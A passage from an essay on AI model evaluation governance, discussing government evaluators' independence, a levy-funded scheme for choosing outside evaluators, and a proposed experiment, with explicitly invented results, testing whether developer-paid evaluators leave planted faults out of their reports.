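Governments can demand access, so they don't need to stay on good terms with developers. They can also combine public test results with secret intelligence about, say, how hackers are using a model. But they aren't automatically independent. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a set of large trials called the Women's Health Initiative. Ellenberg reports that the institute's staff sat in on the monitoring committee's meetings, refused to let it discuss its recommendations without them, and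 at times pressed it about what to recommend. Many committee members depended on government research grants, so they had reason to give in. The institute later changed its rules to allow private sessions.

A government that wants its country to lead in AI, or that uses a developer's models in its army, could put similar pressure on its evaluators. CAISI's agreements with developers are also voluntary, so the American government's evaluators don't currently have the main advantage governments are supposed to have.

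The best arrangement is probably for a public body to choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, guarantee their access and act on what they find, while firms and nonprofits do most of the testing. The EU's power to appoint outside experts already allows something like this. The arrangement could still go wrong if the public body chose evaluators badly or defined their job too narrowly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important risks and protect AI companies more than the public.

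### Testing the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR, so it could already make a rough comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators by giving both the same question and evidence. If METR found a serious problem that Accenture didn't mention, people would suspect that payment had influenced Accenture, but one comparison couldn't rule out that METR was simply better at the work.

An experiment like the one in Gujarat could test whether evaluators' reporting of serious faults depends on who pays and rehires them. An outside body would prepare 40 sets of test results and internal records, each with one serious fault planted in it, and assign evaluators to them at random. For half of the sets, the developer would pay the evaluator and decide whether to hire it again. For the other half, a common fund would pay the evaluator, and future evaluators would be chosen by lot.

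Each evaluator would send its private notes to the outside body before discussing anything with the developer, and write its official report afterwards. The outside body could then compare the two to see which of the faults it found the evaluator was willing to report.

| | Faults in private notes | Faults in official report |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the developer | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Paid by the fund | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

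With these invented results, both groups would be about equally skilled, but the evaluators the developer paid would have left seven faults they had found out of their reports, while the other group would have left out one. That would be a strong argument for a levy. If both groups' reports matched their notes, payment would matter less than critics think, and it would make more sense to choose evaluators by how many faults they find.

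Evaluators might behave better if they knew they were in an experiment, so the outside body would have to mix the planted cases into ordinary work. It could also vary access instead of pay, telling some evaluators that their access was guaranteed for three years and others that the developer would review it after the report. This version might be more useful, because METR's independence from company money does little to protect it from losing access.
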